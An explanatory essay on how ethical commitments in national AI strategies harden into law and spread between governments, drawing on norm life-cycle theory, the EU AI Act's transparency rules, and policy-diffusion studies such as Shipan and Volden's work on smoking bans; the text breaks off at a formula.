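# How new ethical commitments spread through national AI strategies

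## What is an ethical commitment in a national AI strategy, and how much does it bind?

A national AI strategy is a government document devoted solely to artificial intelligence that sets goals, measures and principles for the whole country. These strategies focus mainly on research, skills and economic competitiveness, but nearly all of them also contain ethical commitments, which are statements by the government about how people should make or use AI for the sake of those it affects. For example, a government might state that AI should respect privacy or that its makers should be open about how it works.

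Most of these commitments are similar across countries, but occasionally a government adds a new one. Other governments may then adopt it, ignore it or, more rarely, write it into law. Their response depends partly on the type of document the commitment first appears in, because the same sentence can be an aspiration that a ministry is free to drop in one document and a legal duty backed by fines of millions of euros in another.

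### The growth in strategies

Canada published what most writers treat as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed that year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) reports that 49 countries had a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. The last figure comes from the paper's own search of 205 UN member and non-member states, a little under half of which had a strategy. Another 30 strategies were in preparation, and five governments had called for one but had not started work.

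The number of national AI strategies depends on what one counts. Faveri and Bhasin included any document that was strictly about AI and covered an entire country, whatever its title ("action plan" and "policy framework" both qualified). They left out digital strategies with a chapter on AI and strategies for a single sector, such as defence. They then read and coded 74 strategies in English. Of these, 68 contained a principle of ethical AI use, but fewer than 30 emphasised legislation or regulation. They excluded 11 strategies that had no English text, and acknowledge that they may have missed distinctive principles in those.

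### Who issues the documents, and what follows from a breach

A government or one of its ministries issues the national strategy, usually as a set of objectives with measures under each. For example, the fifth specific objective of the Government of Serbia's *Strategy for Development of Artificial Intelligence in Republic of Serbia 2020 2025* (2021) is "Ethical and safe application of artificial intelligence", and the measures under it include personal data and protection from discrimination. If the government does not carry out its strategy, opponents and journalists can complain, but ordinarily nobody can take the government to court over it, and the next government can write a different one.

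Ethics guidelines are published lists of principles for making and using AI, usually without legal force. Governments, companies, universities, professional bodies and campaign groups issue them, and Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, put the number in the hundreds. Some gain force after publication, and Coghlan and colleagues describe several ways this happens. A company can enforce its own principles on its staff. Medical and legal bodies have begun to put AI principles into their professional codes, which disciplinary panels can take into account. A legislature or regulator can also recognise a set of guidelines as good practice, or accept compliance with them as evidence that a firm has met a legal requirement.

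An intergovernmental recommendation is a joint recommendation by the member states of an international organisation. UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is one, and the OECD's AI Principles work similarly. Other members may criticise a state that ignores a recommendation, but they have no legal claim against it.

Industry groups, regulators or panels of experts write voluntary codes for companies to sign. Some of these codes stand alone, while others are tied to a law, so refusing to sign can have consequences. There are examples of both kinds around the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI across the European Union. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the AI Pact, which invites firms to comply early with the Act's main duties; a firm that declines breaks no rule. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article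 50 of the AI Act*, companies that sign the code of practice on AI-generated content can rely on it to show that they meet the Act's rules on marking and labelling. Companies that don't sign must still follow those rules and prove compliance by some other adequate means, and they may face more requests for information.

A legislature passes a statute. An EU regulation has the same effect and applies directly in every member state. Authorities can investigate a breach of either and impose a penalty.

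A treaty binds a state only once the state has consented to it, normally by ratification, and the treaty has entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. When a state breaks a treaty, an injured state may demand restitution, money or an apology, and may retaliate within limits, for example by suspending aid. The rule that only an injured state can complain suits trade disputes better than ethical ones, because when a government uses an opaque AI system on its own citizens, it is hard to say which other state has been injured.

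Lawyers call rules or principles soft law when states or public bodies adopt them without making them legally enforceable. Strategy principles, government guidelines and intergovernmental recommendations are all soft law. A binding commitment is a duty in a statute, regulation or treaty in force, and breaching it has legal consequences. Hardening is the change from soft law to a binding commitment, which can happen in one step or several.

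### Obligation, precision and delegation

The division into soft and binding is too coarse for many texts. Some treaties contain duties so loose that no state could fail to meet them, and some guidelines give pages of exact instructions. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper in international relations, offers a finer measure. It scores rules on three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

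Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it applies to, making them subject to the law's procedures and remedies. An unconditional duty in language that shows an intent to be bound scores highest. Escape clauses lower the score, and so do duties to "endeavor" to do something. Recommendations and guidelines score lower still, just above texts whose parties expressly deny any intent to be legally bound.

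Precision is the extent to which a rule states unambiguously what it requires, permits or forbids. The least precise rules are so general that nobody could tell whether an act complied with them. Abbott and colleagues contrast "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" with "do not drive recklessly". The speed limit settles in advance what drivers may not do, whereas the ban on recklessness leaves a court to decide case by case afterwards.

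Delegation is how much authority third parties have to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes about it and perhaps add to it. It is highest when courts have binding powers and are open to private complainants, and lowest when there is only political bargaining.

International agreements combine obligation, precision and delegation in many ways. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is binding and precise but delegates little authority. Its predecessor, the 1985 Vienna Convention, is just as binding, but most of its commitments are general exhortations. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, is fairly precise, but its signatories deliberately made it not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues rank such combinations by giving most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision, though they warn against reading the ranking too strictly.

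More precision can come with less delegation. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that a precise rule counts as highly legalized but may involve little delegation. Abbott and colleagues describe the opposite case in American antitrust law, where the statute forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to work out what that means. A strong court can make a vague rule exact over the years, but without a court, the people who interpret the rule are usually those it was meant to restrain.

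Vagueness is often deliberate, too. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states, firms and activists often prefer softer arrangements, even though hard ones have advantages.

### One principle in three forms

An example of an ethical commitment is the principle "AI should be transparent", which appears in varying wording in many strategies. The three-part measure was designed for agreements between states, but its model of hard law is the national statute, so it can be applied fairly easily to domestic documents.

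A strategy might include the clause "The government will promote transparent and trustworthy AI." This creates almost no obligation, because the government promises only to promote something and nobody can sue if it doesn't. The clause also has the lowest level of precision, since "transparent" could mean that a company publishes its training data, that a bank explains why its software refused a loan, or that users are told when they are talking to a chatbot. There is no delegation, because the clause gives no body the job of deciding between these meanings.

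A guideline with a checklist turns the principle into questions for a developer, such as whether the system tells users that they are dealing with a machine, whether a person affected by a decision can get an explanation, and who in the organisation is responsible. Serbia's guidelines work this way. *Serbia adopts ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Schönherr, describes a self-assessment questionnaire for each condition, including transparency. A checklist makes the principle much more precise, because a developer can now give a wrong answer. It barely increases obligation, and it does little to increase delegation as long as the developer assesses itself.

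The statutory version is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. It exempts cases where this is already obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and certain systems authorised by law for detecting or prosecuting crime. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules, do most of the enforcement, and the Commission's AI Office handles a narrower set of cases.

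Obligation and delegation are both high here, but precision is mixed. The duty to inform is clear, but "obvious" is a standard, like "do not drive recklessly", so somebody has to decide what an observant person would notice. The Commission has issued guidelines that, for example, limit the duty to systems built for a genuine two-way exchange and call for a narrow reading of the "obvious" exception. Because these guidelines explain a statute, providers have much more reason to follow them than they would a free-standing list of principles.

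Legislators also narrowed the meaning of "transparent" when they turned the principle into an enforceable rule, at least in Article 50. The article does not require a chatbot's provider to explain how the system arrives at its answers. Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell people that the system is operating, but the article does not require them to say what it is for.

Most governments have not gone so far. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) in jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer at the technical frontier. Only 22% of the provisions they found are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and definitions cluster in guidance and strategies,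 where they have the least effect. Delegation is weak as well, since governments gave almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample power to act on their findings. The study leaves out the United States and China and covers one class of AI, so the 22% figure does not describe ethical commitments in general. It does suggest that governments commonly stop at precise but unenforceable checklists.

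None of the three dimensions measures compliance. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether legal form changes behaviour, which they regarded as an open question. The best evidence they offered was indirect. States take great care over the wording of agreements, which suggests that they think the wording matters.

### What makes a commitment new

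A non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty, so turning the declaration into a treaty makes the commitment more binding but not necessarily new. Changing the wording doesn't make it new either. A government that replaces "trustworthy" with "responsible" has usually committed itself to nothing further. A commitment is new when it contains something that national governments have not already adopted, in one of three respects.

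An ethical commitment may have a new subject of concern, meaning a being or thing for whose sake people should restrain or direct AI. Animals are the obvious example. Coghlan and colleagues found that very few AI ethics guidelines consider them at all.

An ethical commitment may create a new duty towards people whom earlier rules already protected. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual images, with effect from December. Earlier rules protected the people in such images in other ways, but the Act had not banned these systems.

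A commitment can also be new because a government places a familiar duty on somebody who did not bear it before. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally obliges developers of general-purpose models to evaluate them. Existing duties there fall on organisations that deploy or buy AI, on platforms and on firms already under supervision. A government that moved the duty to evaluate to developers would be making a new commitment, even if the test stayed the same.

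Different kinds of commitment can overlap, particularly when a principle becomes law. The principle "AI should be transparent" doesn't give anyone in particular a duty, so Article 50 of the EU AI Act had to specify who must comply before anyone could be fined.

"New" here means new among governments, since universities and campaigns often adopt a commitment earlier. The Montréal Declaration, which the Université de Montréal developed in 2017 after consulting citizens, already referred to the well-being of "all sentient beings". Serbia's government put a related idea into an official national text on 23 March 2023, when it adopted ethics guidelines asking that AI be in harmony with the wellbeing of animals. This clause is worth following because its subject is unusual and it began with little legal force. The Government of Serbia's official notice, *Ethical guidelines for development, use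 of artificial intelligence adopted*, calls the guidelines a "preventive mechanism", and the government approved them by a Conclusion, which is a cabinet decision, not an act of parliament. Two years later, Milenkovic, Vracar and Pesteric (2025) still described a dedicated Serbian AI law as expected soon.

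## How does a new norm come to be accepted by most states?

Serbia's clause on animals began as the choice of one government. Most proposals for a new standard of state behaviour get little further, but a few, such as votes for women, become so widely accepted that hardly any government would argue against them. The best-known account of how this happens is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink. It divides the "life cycle" of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Each stage is dominated by different actors, with different motives and ways of influencing others.

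In this literature, a norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, here states. Finnemore notes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) that the US government could not create a norm against hacking to steal trade secrets just by condemning the practice. A norm began to form only when China, the UK and the other G20 countries signed on. A norm also requires a particular actor to do something. "Information ought to be free" might be a principle, but it isn't a norm, because it doesn't require anyone in particular to act. By this test, many of the principles in AI strategies are not yet norms.

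### Emergence

Some norms grow out of habit. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore, 2016) gives the example of a week-long meeting where people keep returning to the chairs they took on the first day, until everybody thinks of one as "Jane's seat". But most of the norms that matter for policy come from norm entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that campaign for a new norm. For example, Henry Dunant, who founded the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposed in 1863 the rules on treating the wounded that are now at the core of the Geneva Conventions.

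Finnemore and Sikkink attribute norm entrepreneurs' efforts mainly to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Norm entrepreneurs rely mainly on persuasion, since they rarely have the power to force a government to act. Much of this persuasion consists of framing, which means describing a problem so that it is clear what is wrong and who should fix it. Early frames are hard to dislodge, according to Hollis and Finnemore, so a campaign that frames a problem first has an advantage over its rivals.

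Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from. They can build their own, as Dunant did, or work through an existing one, such as a UN agency. An existing organisation spares them from starting from scratch, but its other purposes may shape the norm. Finnemore's example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement with roots in the Cold War, which governments chose to make rules on internet surveillance software. Many critics have argued that those rules put security ahead of the needs of researchers who respond to cyber attacks.

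The first governments that campaigners win over become "norm leaders" and try to recruit others. At this stage, governments seldom adopt the norm without pressure from a domestic movement.

### The tipping point and the cascade

The tipping point comes when enough states have adopted a norm for others to follow without much domestic pressure. The rapid adoption that follows is called a norm cascade. Its main actors are states, international organisations and networks of campaigners. Its main mechanism is socialisation, in which governments conform because this is expected of members of a group they belong to or want to join.

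Finnemore and Sikkink name three motives for accepting a new norm. Governments want legitimacy, because a government that others regard as a pariah finds it harder to get cooperation abroad and loyalty at home. They care about their reputation with other governments. Their leaders also want to be respected by their peers and to think well of themselves.

None of these motives requires a government to believe in the norm. Hollis and Finnemore compare conforming without belief to wearing a necktie, which many people do only when the occasion demands it. Insincere adoption can still have effects. The Soviet government signed the human rights provisions of the 1975 Helsinki Final Act without meaning to honour them, and campaigners then founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch, to press the government to keep its commitments.

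Finnemore and Sikkink offer two tentative hypotheses about when a norm tips. One is that a norm rarely tips before about a third of all states have adopted it. The UN now has 193 members, so the threshold today would be about 64 states, though reaching it doesn't guarantee a cascade.

The other hypothesis is that some states matter more than others. A state is "critical" if the norm's purpose is compromised without its support. For example, a large landmine producer's support for a ban has much more practical effect than the support of a country that has never made or used landmines. Which states are critical therefore depends on the issue.

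### Internalisation

At the end of a norm cascade, people stop arguing about the norm. Few people today discuss whether women should be allowed to vote, for example. Lawyers, professions and bureaucracies dominate this stage, and their motive is conformity. García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) identifies habit and institutionalisation as the mechanisms in Finnemore and Sikkink's account. In practice, an official fills in a form that has a box for the norm, and a trainee learns the norm as part of the job.

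Hollis and Finnemore describe how a government can come to accept a norm that it first followed only to gain trade or avoid sanctions. Its ministries write the norm into their procedures and train staff in it. If the government still complies after the rewards or threats have gone, it has at least partly internalised the norm.

### Votes for women

New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893. Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point for women's suffrage around 1930, when 20 states, about a third of the total, had adopted it. By their account, the norm took more than eighty years to emerge and only about forty to cascade through other states. Before 1930, countries adopted women's suffrage only under strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, governments that faced no such pressure also adopted it.

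*The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997) studied when 133 countries gave women the vote between 1890 and 1990. It found that over the twentieth century, international links came to have more influence on the decision and national political factors less. *The International Women's Movement and Women's Political Representation, 1893–2003* (Paxton, Hughes and Green) covered more than 150 countries and also found that growing international pressure helps to explain women's political gains, including suffrage.

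But the rise in numbers includes countries that did not weigh the norm for themselves. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, sorts the countries that granted women's suffrage by how it came about. In 28% of them, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it. Another 15% gave the vote to all citizens in a single reform. The largest group, 44%, extended it to women gradually, after some men had it. In this group, Teele finds that politicians who faced competition supported reform when they believed that women would, on average, vote for their party.

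Teele's figures show that a curve of adoptions can look like socialisation even when a good deal of coercion and party calculation lay behind it. A cascade is still possible, since the belief that a modern state lets women vote may have influenced the colonial powers and the party leaders too.

### The 1997 ban on landmines

The campaign against anti-personnel mines moved much faster. In the early 1990s most armies regarded these mines as ordinary defensive equipment. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that grew to hundreds of organisations, argued that mines broke the laws of war because they harmed soldiers and children alike and stayed lethal for years after the fighting stopped. It promoted its case with photographs of injured civilians, the support of Diana, Princess of Wales, and figures from Cambodia, where one person in 236 was an amputee, mainly because of mines.

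Belgium banned anti-personnel mines by law in 1995. Talks under an existing UN weapons convention considered only restrictions, so Canada's foreign minister launched separate negotiations for a full ban in October 1996. By May 1997, on Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 60 states supported a ban, just under a third of the UN's 185 members. France and Britain, which both produced mines, backed the ban in mid-1997. On 3 and 4 December, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force on 1 March 1999.

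It's less clear that the critical states made the difference. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, although by Finnemore and Sikkink's definition they were at least as critical as France and Britain. The political scientist Margarita Petrova compared the treaty with the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, which the same powers opposed, and argues that support for both spread rapidly partly because of that opposition. Finnemore similarly thinks the landmine campaign succeeded partly because nobody suspected its leaders of pursuing a geopolitical agenda.

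Critical states seem to matter more for whether a norm achieves its purpose than for whether a cascade starts. *Do Wishes Matter?* (Varda and Popadić, 2025) argues that the main obstacle to joining the Ottawa Treaty is national security. Britain and France could give up mines because they had little prospect of fighting a land war at home, while Russia relies on mines for its defence and the US kept them for South Korea. The paper's evidence is largely the reasons governments give in public, which may be incomplete, but recent events fit its argument well. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty, with Poland's exit taking effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, which Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow. Human Rights Watch's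 *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest toll since 2020.

### What helps a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink expect clear and specific norms to spread more easily than vague ones. They also expect a new norm to spread more easily if campaigners can connect it to one that governments already accept, and if the early adopters are countries that others see as successful and want to resemble. Norms against bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people should do well, particularly when the chain from cause to injury is short. Wars and depressions can also help new norms spread, because they can discredit old ideas and send governments looking for new ones.

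The landmine ban had nearly all of these advantages. The campaign made one demand, a total ban, and could build on existing prohibitions of indiscriminate weapons. The victims were visibly innocent, and the end of the Cold War had turned attention towards the smaller conflicts in which armies and militias were laying mines.

Comparing a success with a failure in the same field shows more about which features of a norm matter than studying a success in which every favourable feature was present. *Adopting New International Health Instruments* (Hesselman and Toebes, 2017) describes one such pair. The members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding treaty on tobacco in 2003, but their 2010 strategy on alcohol is not binding. Both products kill large numbers of people. The paper cites research which found that tobacco campaigners had built a worldwide coalition and agreed on which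 policies reduce harm, while alcohol campaigners remained divided over both the problem and the solution. This supports the emphasis on clarity, but it suggests that clarity is partly something campaigners achieve rather than a fixed property of the norm.

The EU's ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images should spread more easily than Serbia's clause on "harmony" with the wellbeing of animals, because the ban covers a specific act that directly harms an identifiable victim. Serbia's clause is too vague for a developer to know what to avoid, and AI systems usually harm animals less directly.

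### Four criticisms

Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, finds that early studies of norms made a "linear-progress assumption", treating the world as moving steadily towards better standards. The norm life cycle ends with internalisation, but the withdrawals from the landmine treaty show why a further stage might be useful. García Iommi adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another. The political scientist Ryder McKeown made a similar addition, "norm regress", using the US government's revisionism about torture as the example (discussed in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms*, 2012).

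Wayne Sandholtz, another political scientist, proposes a cycle instead of a line. Disputes over how a rule applies lead to arguments that change the rule, and the changed rule leads to new disputes. His example, as Bloomfield summarises it, is looting in war. Napoleon's armies plundered much of Europe when that was still acceptable. After his defeat in 1815, Britain argued successfully against plundering France in return, and states gradually wrote a prohibition into treaties. The Nazis violated it on a huge scale, and the settlement of 1945 then strengthened it.

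Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that norms do not inevitably complete the life cycle and that many never reach a tipping point. Later versions of their model are looser. *International norm development and change* describes one by Preslava Stoeva with seven stages, which can overlap, loop back or end at any point. A model this flexible predicts very little. For tracing a single clause, it seems better to keep the original three stages as a description of the successful case and to record separately when a government weakens or drops its commitment. A norm that loses support may also survive in a narrower form. *Why norms rarely die* argues that governments more often reinterpret norms or carve out exceptions than abandon them, and Ukraine's "suspension" of a treaty that it has not left is an example.

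Critics also complain that researchers mostly studied norms that succeeded. Bloomfield thinks this left resistance almost unexamined, except where it failed, and he proposes studying the "norm antipreneurs" who defend the existing order. Finnemore accepts that failure "may even be the dominant outcome". This answers the charge that she overlooked failure, but the evidence still comes mostly from successful norms. If failed norms were, on average, just as clear and as concerned with bodily harm, the list of helpful features wouldn't explain why some norms succeed, and studying only successes can't rule that out. I would treat the features as reasonable expectations that still need testing against failures. The contrast between tobacco and alcohol is a small start on that testing.

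A third objection is that the model assumes a norm's content stays the same as it spreads. Governments that sign up to the same words often disagree about what the words require, which the later discussion of localisation covers for AI principles. Antje Wiener, whose work Bloomfield reviews, observes that states seldom dispute a fundamental norm such as the protection of human rights, but do dispute the procedures for carrying it out, such as military intervention to stop atrocities. Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True go further and, in Varda and Popadić's summary, treat norms as processes whose meaning people keep contesting, so there is no finished norm to spread.

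In their defence, early researchers kept a norm's content constant partly to make their work comparable with rival theories in international relations. That works tolerably well for landmines, where a treaty defines the banned weapon, but badly for a word like "fairness". Finnemore has since accepted much of the criticism, writing that each new application of a norm refines what it requires. García Iommi argues that even internalised norms remain contested. Anyone counting adoptions can allow for this by recording what each government asks of whom, and counting two clauses as the same norm only when both match.

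The last criticism is that "a third" is a rule of thumb. It rests mainly on two cases, and researchers identified the tipping points in hindsight. They don't fully agree on the dates either. Finnemore and Sikkink say 60 states had backed the landmine ban by May 1997, while Varda and Popadić place that moment at the Oslo negotiations in September. Whether a third of states have adopted a norm also depends on what counts as adoption. In the landmine case it was a statement of support, which demands far less of a government than ratification.

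Other norms have spread quickly after starting with fewer states. The US and China agreed in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking, the UK joined them in October, and the G20 endorsed the norm in November. Hollis and Finnemore thought a cascade might be under way, though the G20 has far fewer members than a third of the world's states. American officials soon said that Chinese spying continued.

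Finnemore and Sikkink themselves qualified the figure because states differ in influence. Hollis and Finnemore add that social science offers little help in predicting cascades. The change in which states adopt a norm is a more useful guide. If governments start adopting it when nobody at home has asked them to, the norm has probably tipped, whether 40 states have adopted it or 80.

### The stages in national AI strategies

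In *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Pakpahan and Ermansyah apply the norm life cycle to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a pledge that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. They find that international organisations, companies and civil society all promoted its principles, but that unequal capacity between countries and resistance from key actors held the principles back. Companies as well as public bodies sign the Rome Call, so counting its signatories can't show whether a threshold of states has been reached. A better measure is the text of national strategies and guidelines, read clause by clause in date order.

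In the emergence stage, a clause would appear in the strategies of a few governments, and an identifiable campaign would be behind each appearance. A researcher could look for campaigners' submissions to public consultations, their names on the drafting committee, and earlier versions of the clause in declarations by universities or charities. If a clause has no such history, a single official may have added it, and it may disappear when that official leaves.

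In a cascade, the share of new strategies that contain the clause would rise sharply, including strategies from countries where nobody had campaigned for it. Governments would start to justify the clause by pointing to what other countries or international bodies have done. A sharp rise alone would not prove a cascade, because governments that face the same problem at the same time may reach the same answer independently. Telling the two apart takes evidence of influence, which the next section covers.

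The threshold of 64 states is hard to reach through national AI strategies because only 95 exist, so about two-thirds of them would have to contain the same principle. Nearly all of them mention ethical use, but by Finnemore's test "AI should be ethical" is too vague to be a norm. Fewer strategies will contain any specific duty, and so far only Serbia's has a clause on animals.

Which states are critical also depends on the commitment. For a duty on the developers of the most capable models, the United States and China are critical, because most of those developers are based there. For a rule about how a government uses AI on its own citizens, no foreign state is critical in the same sense, since each country can achieve the rule's purpose within its own borders.

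Internalisation is the hardest stage to see in a strategy because most of the evidence is elsewhere, in procurement contracts, civil service training, professional codes, and budgets that pay for staff. Other signs are that the commitment survives a change of government and that officials who depart from it feel obliged to explain themselves. Once everyone takes a principle for granted, drafters may stop mentioning it, just as a modern transport plan doesn't say that drivers should stop at red lights. When a clause disappears from a new edition, the commitment may therefore have become routine or been abandoned, and a researcher can tell which only by looking at what ministries do.

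## Why does one government copy another's principle, and how can copying be shown?

Governments can arrive at the same principle without copying one another. For example, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, education ministries in many countries faced it at about the same time. Two ministries that responded with a rule on AI-written homework may never have read each other's documents.

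Political scientists distinguish between diffusion and convergence. Policy diffusion happens when one government's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice. Convergence is growing similarity between countries' policies, whatever its cause. Gilardi (2012) points out in *Transnational diffusion* that diffusion need not end in convergence. A government might study a neighbour's AI law, dislike the results and become less likely to pass one.

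The difficulty of telling copying from coincidence is known as Galton's problem. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton commented on a conference paper that compared marriage customs across many peoples. He asked how independent the customs were, since some tribes might have taken them from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original". Likewise, if thirty governments took an AI principle from one document, a researcher who treats them as thirty separate decisions will badly overstate the evidence about why governments choose that principle. *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics* (Harrison, 2024) cites earlier research that could not settle whether the groups that publish AI principles influence one another, draw on the same studies or work independently.

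In their introduction to a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) treat independent choice as the null hypothesis, the explanation that stands until evidence rules it out. To reject it, a researcher has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when governments adopt a policy.

A graph of adoptions over time can't settle whether governments copied one another. Simmons and colleagues show that privatisation, financial openness and democracy all spread in an S-shaped curve in the 1980s and 1990s, with a slow start, a rapid rise and then a levelling off. Diffusion typically produces such a curve, but independent choices would too if a few countries became ready for a policy early, most at about the same time and a few late.

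### Four reasons to copy

Simmons and colleagues name four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, emulation, competition and coercion. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) uses the same four but calls emulation "imitation". Each mechanism should leave a different trace in AI documents.

A government learns when it looks at how a policy worked elsewhere and changes its own expectations. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who avoids a hot burner after seeing somebody else touch it. To find evidence of learning, researchers can look for strategies that cite evaluations of foreign policies, such as one that reports what another country's transparency rule cost firms and then adjusts the rule. A list of foreign strategies in an appendix is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the drafters knew of them. Learning can go wrong, since policymakers may notice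 mainly the results that suit their ideology.

Emulation means copying a policy because of who has adopted it. Shipan and Volden's example is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Emulation drives much of a norm cascade. In an AI document, the signs of emulation are borrowed wording and appeals to "leading countries" or "international best practice", without any discussion of whether the principle works.

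Governments may copy a principle because they compete for trade and investment. According to *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011), competition theorists argue that countries lower the cost of doing business to attract investors and sell exports. But market pressure can also raise standards if firms need to meet a large market's rules to sell there. The evidence for this kind of copying is an argument about market access, such as a ministry's claim that its software companies need rules compatible with the EU's. Competition can also hold a principle back, when a government drops a duty because rival countries don't impose it.

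Coercion is the use of power to change a weaker government's options. Simmons and colleagues count military threats, economic rewards and penalties, and control over information or expertise as forms of it. In AI policy, the usual evidence of coercion would be a condition for aid, a trade deal or membership of an organisation, followed by a clause that meets it. A country that wants to join the EU, such as Serbia, might pass a law that cites the EU act it has to comply with. Even then, the government may have wanted the policy anyway. Simmons and colleagues cite research arguing that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

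Gilardi would prefer to leave conditions imposed by a stronger body, such as those attached to a loan, out of the definition of diffusion, because governments under them aren't responding to one another as equals. He includes them because much of the literature does. It helps to count these cases separately when tracing a principle. A government that adopted a clause to obtain a loan may drop it once it has the money, and its adoption is little evidence of whether other governments find the clause attractive.

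Copying is also easier to detect in some kinds of text than in others. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, as reported by Gilardi, distinguishes principles, which set a general direction, from models, which are one specific way of organising a policy. Chile's privatised pension system of the 1980s was a model, and other countries could adopt it without major changes. "Universal health coverage" is a principle, and countries pursue it in very different ways. "AI should be fair" is also a principle, and two ministries could easily write it independently. A law that sorts AI systems into the same risk levels as the EU's, with the same examples under each, is much harder to explain by coincidence.

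### Smoking bans in American cities

Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on anti-smoking laws. They took the 675 US cities with at least 50,000 people in 2000 and recorded when each adopted three kinds of law between 1975 and 2000: restrictions on smoking in government buildings, restrictions in restaurants, and limits on young people's access to tobacco. Since they couldn't observe the motives of mayors and councillors, they chose for each mechanism a measure that should be related to adoption if that mechanism was at work.

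The table shows the results of testing each mechanism separately, after allowing for city and state features such as income, education and the share of adults who smoked. Odds are the chance of adopting divided by the chance of not adopting. Because a city without a given law had only about a 1.5% chance of adopting it in a year, changes in odds here are close to changes in probability.

| Mechanism | Measure | Association with a city's odds of adopting |
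|---|---|---|
| Learning | Share of the state's population covered by local laws of the same kind | 49% higher for every 10 percentage points |
| Competition | Population of nearby cities without the law, relative to the city's own | 33% lower for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Imitation | Whether the nearest bigger city in the state has the law | About three times as high |
| Coercion | Whether the state has its own law | 26% lower |
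| Coercion | Whether state law prevents cities from acting | 94% lower |

Coercion in this case stopped laws from spreading. The tobacco industry, which was losing in city councils, lobbied state legislatures to take away the councils' power to pass these laws. Shipan and Volden cite North Carolina, which gave localities three months to pass their own rules before its ban on local action took effect. The localities passed 89 rules, compared with 16 in all the years before.

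The measures overlap, because a large neighbour that bans smoking is at once a source of information, a competitor and an example to imitate. When Shipan and Volden tested all the mechanisms together, each still had an effect, but the effect of imitation shrank most. A city whose nearest bigger neighbour had acted had about 1.58 times the odds of adopting, rather than three times. Studies that test a single mechanism can therefore attribute the effects of the others to it.

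They then used timing as a check. Imitation should fade quickly, because a council that wants to look like a leading city will copy it soon or turn to something else. Evidence about a law's effects stays useful for years. When they used measures from two years earlier, the estimated effect of imitation fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Imitation also weakened with city size. A city of 50,000 had 59% higher odds of adopting if its nearest bigger neighbour had the law, but the figure was 34% for a city of 500,000, and the effect disappeared at about 1.2 million people. Large cities learned more from others, probably because they have more professional staff.

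The learning result is the least secure of the four. Shipan and Volden had no record of councillors studying results, so they measured the opportunity to learn. They justify this by arguing that smoking restrictions proved effective and cities rarely repealed them, so a city that looked at the evidence would usually have found a success. Cities in the same state may also share newspapers and campaigners, which the controls may not fully capture.

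The approach would be harder to apply to AI principles because few governments have measured what their ethical commitments achieved. A researcher could not assume that a country exposed to a commitment had seen it succeed.

### The yearly chance of adoption

Shipan and Volden used a method called discrete-time event history analysis, which is now the standard statistical test for diffusion. The data contain one row for each government in each year. The outcome is 0 until the year in which the government adopts the policy, when it is 1. After that the government drops out of the data, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The model estimates the chance that a government adopts in a given year if it has not done so already:

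p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bX + cD))

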